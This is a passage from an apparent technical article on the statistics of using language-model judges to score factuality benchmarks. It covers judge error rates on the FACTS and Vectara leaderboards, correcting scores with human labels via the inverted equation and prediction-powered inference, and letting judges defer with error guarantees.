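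The old judges rejected far fewer of the unsupported responses in this sample than in the 2024 one. The newer responses may have contained subtler errors, or the annotators may have been stricter. Either way, the judges' error rates measured in 2024 no longer predicted their performance well.

If the new judges' error rates were the same for every system, a system that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, and one that made an unsupported claim in every response would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top system, scored 74.2%, so judge errors could account for much of the gap between its score and 100%.

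At the low end, o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, both below the supposed minimum. Disqualified responses explain some of this, but they lowered scores by only 1 to 5 points in the original version. The minimum is also uncertain because it is based on only 68 unsupported responses. Sampling error could explain o3's score but is unlikely to explain o4-mini's. The judges probably rejected a larger share of o4-mini's unsupported responses than of those in the test sample, which would mean the judges' error rates vary between systems here too.

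The published margins of about ±2 points don't include any of this. They match what one would expect from the choice of prompts alone.

### Vectara's two leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models by how faithfully they summarise articles since 2023. Its original leaderboard, which covered more than 130 models by 2025, uses one small trained detector, HHEM. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, tested an open version of the detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, on whole summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 76.6% on summaries by older systems, 69.4% on summaries of council meetings, 64.4% on RAGTruth summaries and 52.6% on FaithBench. The last figure is unfairly low because FaithBench's developers used this detector, among others, to find difficult articles.

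Vectara later rebuilt this leaderboard with a larger, harder dataset and a new evaluation method. According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, the number of articles rose from 1,000 to more than 7,700 and the summarisation prompt changed, because too many models had clustered near the top. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a third-party guide, lists HHEM-2.3 as the current detector and May 2026 as the latest update.

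A model's old and new scores therefore come from different articles and a different prompt, and probably from a different version of the detector. Any of these differences could explain a change in its hallucination rate. The agreement figures for HHEM-2.1-Open don't measure how well HHEM-2.3 matches human judgments.

Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the ranking because the articles aren't public. It is even unclear which version of the earlier detector the leaderboard used. Tamber and colleagues wrote that it relied on the open version, while Vectara says in its blog post *Hallucination Detection* that the commercial version powers the leaderboard.

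Vectara's other leaderboard uses FaithJudge, which includes annotated examples in the prompt. The leaderboard relies on a single judge, o3-mini-high, to save money. Tamber and colleagues tested the effect of using only one judge by having three models judge one another's 511 responses. The table gives the share of responses that each judge accepted.

| System | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
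|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.8% | 93.9% | 86.1% |
| o3-mini-high | 87.5% | 94.3% | 81.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.5% | 85.9% | 78.5% |

The score for o3-mini-high ranges from 82% to 94% depending on the judge, but the models' ranking is more stable. All three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last, and they disagree only about the order of the top two, whose scores differ by 0.4 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash is the judge. None of the three judges ranks its own responses first.

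Tamber and colleagues plan to replace the judge when a better one becomes available. To keep the scores comparable, they would have to run the new judge on the old responses as well.

### When rankings survive

Developers often defend model judges by saying that only the ranking matters, so it's fine if every score is too high or too low. Under the equation, this defence holds if the judge has the same error rates on every system. It also holds when the error rates differ, if the true gap between the systems is large enough to outweigh that difference.

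The true gap needed for two systems to be ranked correctly depends on how much the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 on system A, and a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.6 on system B. If 85% of B's claims are supported, these differences add 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0575, or 5.75 points, to B's score. The judge also shrinks true gaps to 60% of their size, so A has to be better than B by more than 5.75 ÷ 0.6, or 9.6 points, to score higher.

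*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, July 2026) provides a good example of a ranking that holds up. In the study, a small model running on a laptop wrote research briefs with citations. The eight configurations varied how much of each source the model saw, from 400 to 1,500 characters, and whether the sources were the correct papers or ones found by a search. Two small trained judges then checked whether each cited source supported its claim.

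The judges agreed on only 74.9% of 9,226 claims, with a kappa of 0.50, but their overall support rates were 51% and 52%. With the correct papers, showing the model more text raised the support rate from 37% to 58% according to one judge and from 42% to 65% according to the other. The improvement remained when Chaganti moved the first judge's threshold anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

Small differences were less reliable. With 1,500 characters per source, one judge gave correct and retrieved papers nearly the same score (58.0% and 58.1%), while the other scored the correct papers almost 4 points higher. The two judges ranked 25 of the 28 pairs of configurations in the same order, and the other three pairs were all less than 5 points apart.

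This study favoured a stable ranking because one model wrote all the briefs, and its style probably changed little between configurations. Chaganti didn't compare either judge with human labels on these texts. If the model copied more wording when it saw more of the source, both judges might have rewarded the copying, and their agreement wouldn't reveal it.

The original FACTS judges also agreed on large differences and disagreed on small ones. On the public prompts, all three ranked the same three models at the bottom, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself first while the other two ranked it fourth. Jacovi and colleagues combined the judges' rankings with a voting method and got the same order as from the average scores. The ranking therefore depends less on how they combined the verdicts, but both methods use the same verdicts and would keep any error that the judges share.

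Comparing judges' rankings with human rankings is a better test, and the results vary with the judge and the systems ranked. On FaithBench, FaithJudge came much closer to the human ranking than HHEM did, while the video rankings with MiRAGE covered too few systems to support firm conclusions. In the current FACTS results, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro between 69.0% and 69.9%. Modest differences in how the judges treat these models' writing could change the order of these four, but are much less likely to move any of them below GPT-4.1, which scored 45.6%.

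Godbole and Jia recommend that anyone who reports that one system makes fewer unsupported claims than another check the judge on labelled claims from both. A pooled sample can miss a difference between the judge's error rates on the two systems. For a leaderboard, this means labelling some responses from each new system, at least when its score is close to another system's.

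## Correcting a benchmark score with human labels, and when a judge should defer

Developers who have labelled some of a system's claims can use those labels to estimate the score human annotators would have given the system, while the judge still checks most of the claims. They can also use the labels to decide which claims people should check instead of the judge.

### Inverting the reported rate

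The equation in the previous section gives the reported rate for a known support rate *s*. Solving it for *s* gives

s = (reported rate + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1).

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 accepts 78% of 1,000 claims. The corrected rate is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.80, so the raw score was two percentage points too low. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (ICML 2026).

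The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 claims, the raw rate has a standard error of about 0.013. Dividing by 0.6 raises this to 0.022, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. In practice they come from a labelled sample, which adds more uncertainty:

variance = [r(1 − r) ÷ n + s² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ m₁ + (1 − s)² × TNR(1 − TNR) ÷ m₀] ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)².

Here *r* is the reported rate, *n* is the number of claims the judge checked, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of labelled claims that are supported and unsupported. With 100 of each, the standard error in the example is 0.048. Running the judge on more claims reduces only the part that contains *n*, so the standard error would still be 0.043 with unlimited claims.

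To compute the confidence interval, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind TPR and TNR, and about two of each to the count of accepted claims, which makes the interval more reliable when the counts are small. They also shift its centre slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 91%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 75% to 81%, which looks much more precise but only just includes the corrected estimate.

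### How to divide the labels

Labels for supported and unsupported claims don't reduce the uncertainty equally. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of them when the judge is fairly accurate:

m₀ ≈ m₁ × (1 ÷ r − 1) × √((1 − TNR) ÷ (1 − TPR)).

In the example, this means about half as many unsupported claims as supported ones (66 and 134 out of 200), which lowers the standard error from 0.048 to 0.045. To apply the rule, developers first label a small pilot sample, such as ten claims of each kind, and use it to estimate the error rates.

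Nobody knows which claims are unsupported until someone has labelled them. If 20% are unsupported, annotators have to check about 330 random claims to find 66 unsupported ones. The share of supported claims among those 330 already estimates the support rate, with a standard error of only 0.022. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this screening can require extra human work, which they leave out of their comparison of the two approaches. The rule is most useful when developers already have a suitable collection of labelled claims.

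### How well the correction works

Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with 1,000 judged items, 200 labelled items and the same error rates as in the example. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 1 and repeated the simulation 10,000 times for each. The corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the rate where the two kinds of error cancel out.

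They also tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. GPT-4.1-mini estimated how often each of six older models won, and the researchers used a random 10% of the human votes to measure its errors. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average error for all six models. The intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate systems with similar scores.

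The correction can matter a lot when the outcome being counted is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. It recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. With these error rates, the correction hardly changes a raw rate of 20%, but it lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches at that lower rate are errors. A factuality benchmark has the same problem when it counts unsupported claims and few claims are unsupported.

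### When human labels alone do better

The correction uses human labels to measure the judge, but annotators could use the same effort to measure the system directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. With many labels from a random sample and an unlimited number of judged claims, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone if

s(1 − s) > [s × TPR(1 − TPR) + (1 − s) × TNR(1 − TNR)] ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)².

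In the running example, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.32, so annotators working alone would need half as many labels for the same precision.

A judge with equal TPR and TNR helps only if both are above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, when half the claims are supported. If both are 90%, the judge helps when the support rate is between 17% and 83%. For a system with a support rate of 95%, both rates need to be about 96%. This condition becomes harder to meet as the systems on a factuality benchmark improve.

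None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between responses. Similarly, when Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to exam questions, the judge saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. These results assume the ideal division of labels, no screening and free use of the judge, so real savings would be smaller.

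A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it saved human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly and reduced the number of labels needed by almost a third. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the text questions correctly, so a judge could be accurate overall and still miss many of its errors, as happened with the judges of student feedback.

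### Prediction-powered inference

The comparison so far treats the judge and the human labels as alternatives. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them. The estimate is

judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled claims + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled claims.

Suppose annotators label 200 random claims and find 160 supported, while the judge accepts 156 of the 200. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (160 − 156) ÷ 200 = 0.02. If the judge accepts 78% of another 1,000 claims, the corrected estimate of the share supported is 0.78 + 0.02 = 0.80. The method doesn't need separate estimates of TPR and TNR.

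A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

human support rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled claims − judge's rate on the labelled claims).

If the judge accepts fewer claims in the large set than in the labelled sample, the labelled claims were probably better supported than average, so the estimate moves down. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI.

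The next table compares the methods on the running example, with human labels for 200 randomly chosen claims and 1,000 other claims. The standard errors come from the published formulas, using the best λ (0.47) for PPI++.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Inverted equation | 0.045 |
| Ordinary PPI | 0.029 |
| Human labels alone | 0.028 |
| PPI++ | 0.024 |

With PPI++, the 200 labels are as informative as about 280 would be without the judge. Even if this judge checked an unlimited number of claims, the 200 labels would be only as informative as about 300.

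In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with large random samples, ordinary PPI is more precise than the inverted equation unless the judge is perfect. They also show that PPI++ is more precise still, and that for yes/no verdicts no other standard method can be more precise than PPI++ without further information about each item.

They also compared the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with ordinary PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with the inverted equation. The inverted equation's intervals were of little use because they covered most of the possible range. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given an interval about 0.25 wide, so PPI++ probably gained nothing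 from these judges, which were only somewhat better than chance.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier evidence that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. Its software therefore requires at least 15 labelled items, though a precise score needs more.

### The assumptions behind the two corrections

PPI assumes that the labelled claims are a random sample of those the score covers. Suppose developers choose a sample in which half the claims are unsupported. At its usual error rates, the judge accepts 60% of this sample, so the average difference between human and judge is −0.10. Adding this to the 78% from the full benchmark gives 68%, which is 12 points too low. The inverted equation still gives 80%, because it only requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the sample and the full benchmark.

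Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in a simulation. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a different correction based on the judge's numerical scores, also found it. When the share of correct answers differed between the labelled sample and the test data, the inverted equation's average error stayed below 0.007, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 0.14.

But error rates often differ between systems. In the earlier example, system A had a higher true rate than system B (90% against 85%) but a lower score (79.5% against 85.3%). If developers apply B's error rates to both systems, A's score falls to 76.2% and B's becomes 85.0%, so the correction widens B's lead even though A has the higher true rate. A similar problem could explain why inverting the equation with one system's error rates failed on most of the RAGTruth texts.

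In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler of the jobs company Indeed had Mistral Large judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
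| Inverted equation, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Inverted equation, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

On biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind when it was ahead, and the interval did not reveal the error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. PPI++ has no systematic error when the labels are a random sample, so the overestimate may be due to chance in the sampling.

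Fiedler recommends checking TPR + TNR − 1 for each system, with a confidence interval for the difference between systems. On biology, this quantity was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing error rates between them. On mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a significant gap between two nearly equal models. Passing the check therefore doesn't make it safe to share error rates, especially when scores are close.

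Another warning sign is a corrected rate below 0% or above 100%, as would happen with o4-mini's FACTS score. Replacing such a rate with 0% or 100% would hide the evidence that the error rates used in the correction don't fit that system.

If the difference has a known cause, developers can correct for it. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results. For a support judge, developers could also group claims by how much wording they share with their sources. Each group needs enough human labels of its own to estimate its error rates.

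### Letting the judge defer

Corrections improve the overall score but don't identify which verdicts are wrong. If individual verdicts matter, for example because developers read the rejected claims, the judge can assess only the claims on which its confidence is high enough and leave the rest to people. The percentage of claims it assesses is its coverage.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to choose the confidence threshold with a guarantee on how often the judge disagrees with people. The method starts with a very high threshold, takes the labelled items on which the judge's confidence exceeds it, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people. It uses that count to calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step, repeating the calculation, and stops before the upper limit exceeds the rate the user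 allows.

Suppose a user allows 10% disagreement and wants to be 90% sure of staying within it. If 200 labelled items are above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8%, still below 10%, but the upper limit is 11.1%, so the threshold fails.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence if disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls, but a better measure lets the judge answer more items. Jung and colleagues prompted the model five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's preferences, and averaged its probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, this reduced ECE from 0.196 to 0.039. With random labels in the examples, ECE still fell to 0.079, so much of the improvement probably came from averaging over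 varied prompts rather than simulating annotators.

They also saved money by asking Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5-turbo if Mistral's confidence was too low, and GPT-4-turbo last. The table gives their results on the summaries, with 500 labelled items, a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Which verdicts to accept | Coverage | Splits that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
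| All of GPT-4-turbo's | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo's, with confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo's, if observed disagreement is below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in turn, with the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold chosen from labelled data failed in about half of the splits without the safety margin. Adding the margin raised the success rate to the promised 90% and left coverage almost the same, though the judge still left 44% of the comparisons unanswered.

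### Searching for evidence before deferring

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) add a web search before the judge abstains. The judge first decides without search results whether an answer to a question is correct. If it is too uncertain, it receives the top three results and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The method chooses an uncertainty threshold for each attempt so that an upper limit on the error rate among all accepted verdicts stays below the user's target.

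The researchers tested this on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using half of each dataset to choose the thresholds. The table gives the average coverage when Qwen3-14B judged answers by Qwen3-8B.

| Dataset | 5% error allowed | 10% | 20% | 20%, without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% | 35% |
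| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% | 14% |

Search greatly increased coverage, but few verdicts met a strict error limit. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. It also did so when the researchers repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later, although more than half of the pages had changed.

The formal guarantee is narrower than these results suggest. Badshah and colleagues prove it for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs and picks the one with the highest coverage, which favours pairs that look good by luck. They also tested a stricter version that corrects for this. In the main experiments, another language model supplied the labels by comparing answers with reference answers, so the measured errors are disagreements with that model rather than with people.

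A support judge can't use the search step in this form, because new evidence from the web could turn an unsupported claim into a supported one. It could instead look again at the original evidence, for example by reading the whole document after checking short passages or by viewing more frames of a video.

### What deferral does to a benchmark score

A benchmark can't simply drop the claims on which the judge defers. Suppose the judge answers 600 of 1,000 claims and defers on the other 400, and that 90% of the answered claims and 60% of the deferred ones are supported. The overall support rate is 78%, but dropping the deferred claims would raise it to 90%. Systems that write hard-to-check claims would gain the most.

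A guarantee of 90% agreement also allows up to 60 wrong verdicts among the 600. If all 60 were wrong acceptances, the overall score would be six points too high. Annotators therefore need to label some answered claims as well as some deferred ones. Weighting each group's result by the group's size then gives an unbiased overall rate, even if the judge's confidence scores are poorly calibrated.

Choi and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on GPT-5.5's exam answers, grouped by the model's confidence. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many labels went to small groups. The gain from grouping is modest, but it doesn't depend on a judge's error rates.

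### When a guarantee no longer applies

All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the labelled ones. Tests of a related method, conformal factuality, show what can happen when they don't. It deletes low-scoring claims from a response so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is factual. For each labelled response, the method finds the lowest score threshold that removes every false claim. With 50 labelled responses and a target of 90%, it sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 46th for new responses.

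*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of labelled claims. One set came from the same model and questions as the test data, and the other was an existing set of 50 examples with claims written by GPT-4. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of fully factual responses could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods kept the share above the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they didn't keep it there consistently for other models.

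The researchers then replaced some true claims in the test data with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further factuality fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data brought factuality back to the target, but the method then deleted every claim in many more responses. The guarantee counts an empty response as factual, so a system can meet the target even when it returns empty responses to users.

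*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to image descriptions. With 400 labelled images and 100 test images from the same dataset, the share of acceptable descriptions matched the target for all four models tested. But GPT-4o had labelled the claims about these images, so a description with an invented object counted as correct if GPT-4o overlooked the object. A guarantee about human agreement needs human labels on the kind of material the judge will evaluate.

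### A procedure for a benchmark maker

The developers should finalize the judge, its prompt, its threshold and the way they split responses into claims before collecting labels for the correction. The correction needs labels that were not used to choose these settings. Two annotators should label some of the same claims, because the correction can only recover the rate that these annotators would have reported, including any mistakes they make.

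The developers should then draw a random sample of prompts and have annotators label every claim in each system's responses to them, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Using the same prompts for all systems makes comparisons more precise. Labelling whole responses matters because many benchmarks average a score over responses, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that standard PPI doesn't work when people label smaller units than the score uses. With whole responses labelled, the developers can apply standard PPI to the difference between the human score and the judge's score for each response.

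The number of labels needed depends on the desired margin of error. The table gives the approximate number of random, independent claims to label per system for a 95% interval, if 80% of claims are supported and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. The last two columns assume that the judge also checks a very large number of other claims.

| Margin | Human labels alone | PPI++ | Inverted equation |
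|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 250 | 160 | 490 |
| ±3 points | 680 | 450 | 1,350 |
| ±2 points | 1,540 | 1,020 | 3,040 |

Claims from the same response aren't independent, so benchmarks need more labels than they would if claims were independent. If each response has ten claims and the correlation between their labels is 0.2, 400 claims give only about as much information as 140 independent ones. It is better to label many short responses than a few long ones, and the confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts. A reasonable plan is to label about 250 claims per system first, then add more for systems whose intervals overlap.

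PPI++ with separate labels for each system is the best default. The inverted equation is useful when the labelled claims have a different support rate from the benchmark and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are the same in both. If the judge adds little precision, the developers can report the human-labelled rate alone.

A benchmark report should include the raw and corrected rates, the correction method, and the interval with the sources of uncertainty it includes. For each system, it should also give the judge's true positive rate, true negative rate and the number of labels behind each. If 95% of claims are supported, 250 labels include only about 12 unsupported claims, and a true negative rate based on 12 claims could easily be wrong by 20 points. If the judge can defer, the report should also give its coverage for each system and the rule for scoring the remaining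 claims. When the judge's error rates clearly differ between two systems, or it barely separates good claims from bad ones, Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.

Developers who change the judge or its prompt don't need new human labels. They can run the new version on the stored claims, measure its error rates again and rescore every system. They need new labels when they add a system, change the sources or the medium, or start testing much longer responses. If the judge has a deferral threshold, people should also regularly check a random sample of the verdicts it gives. If the limit is 10% disagreement and people disagree with 20 of 100 such verdicts, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developers should choose a new threshold before they use the judge again.
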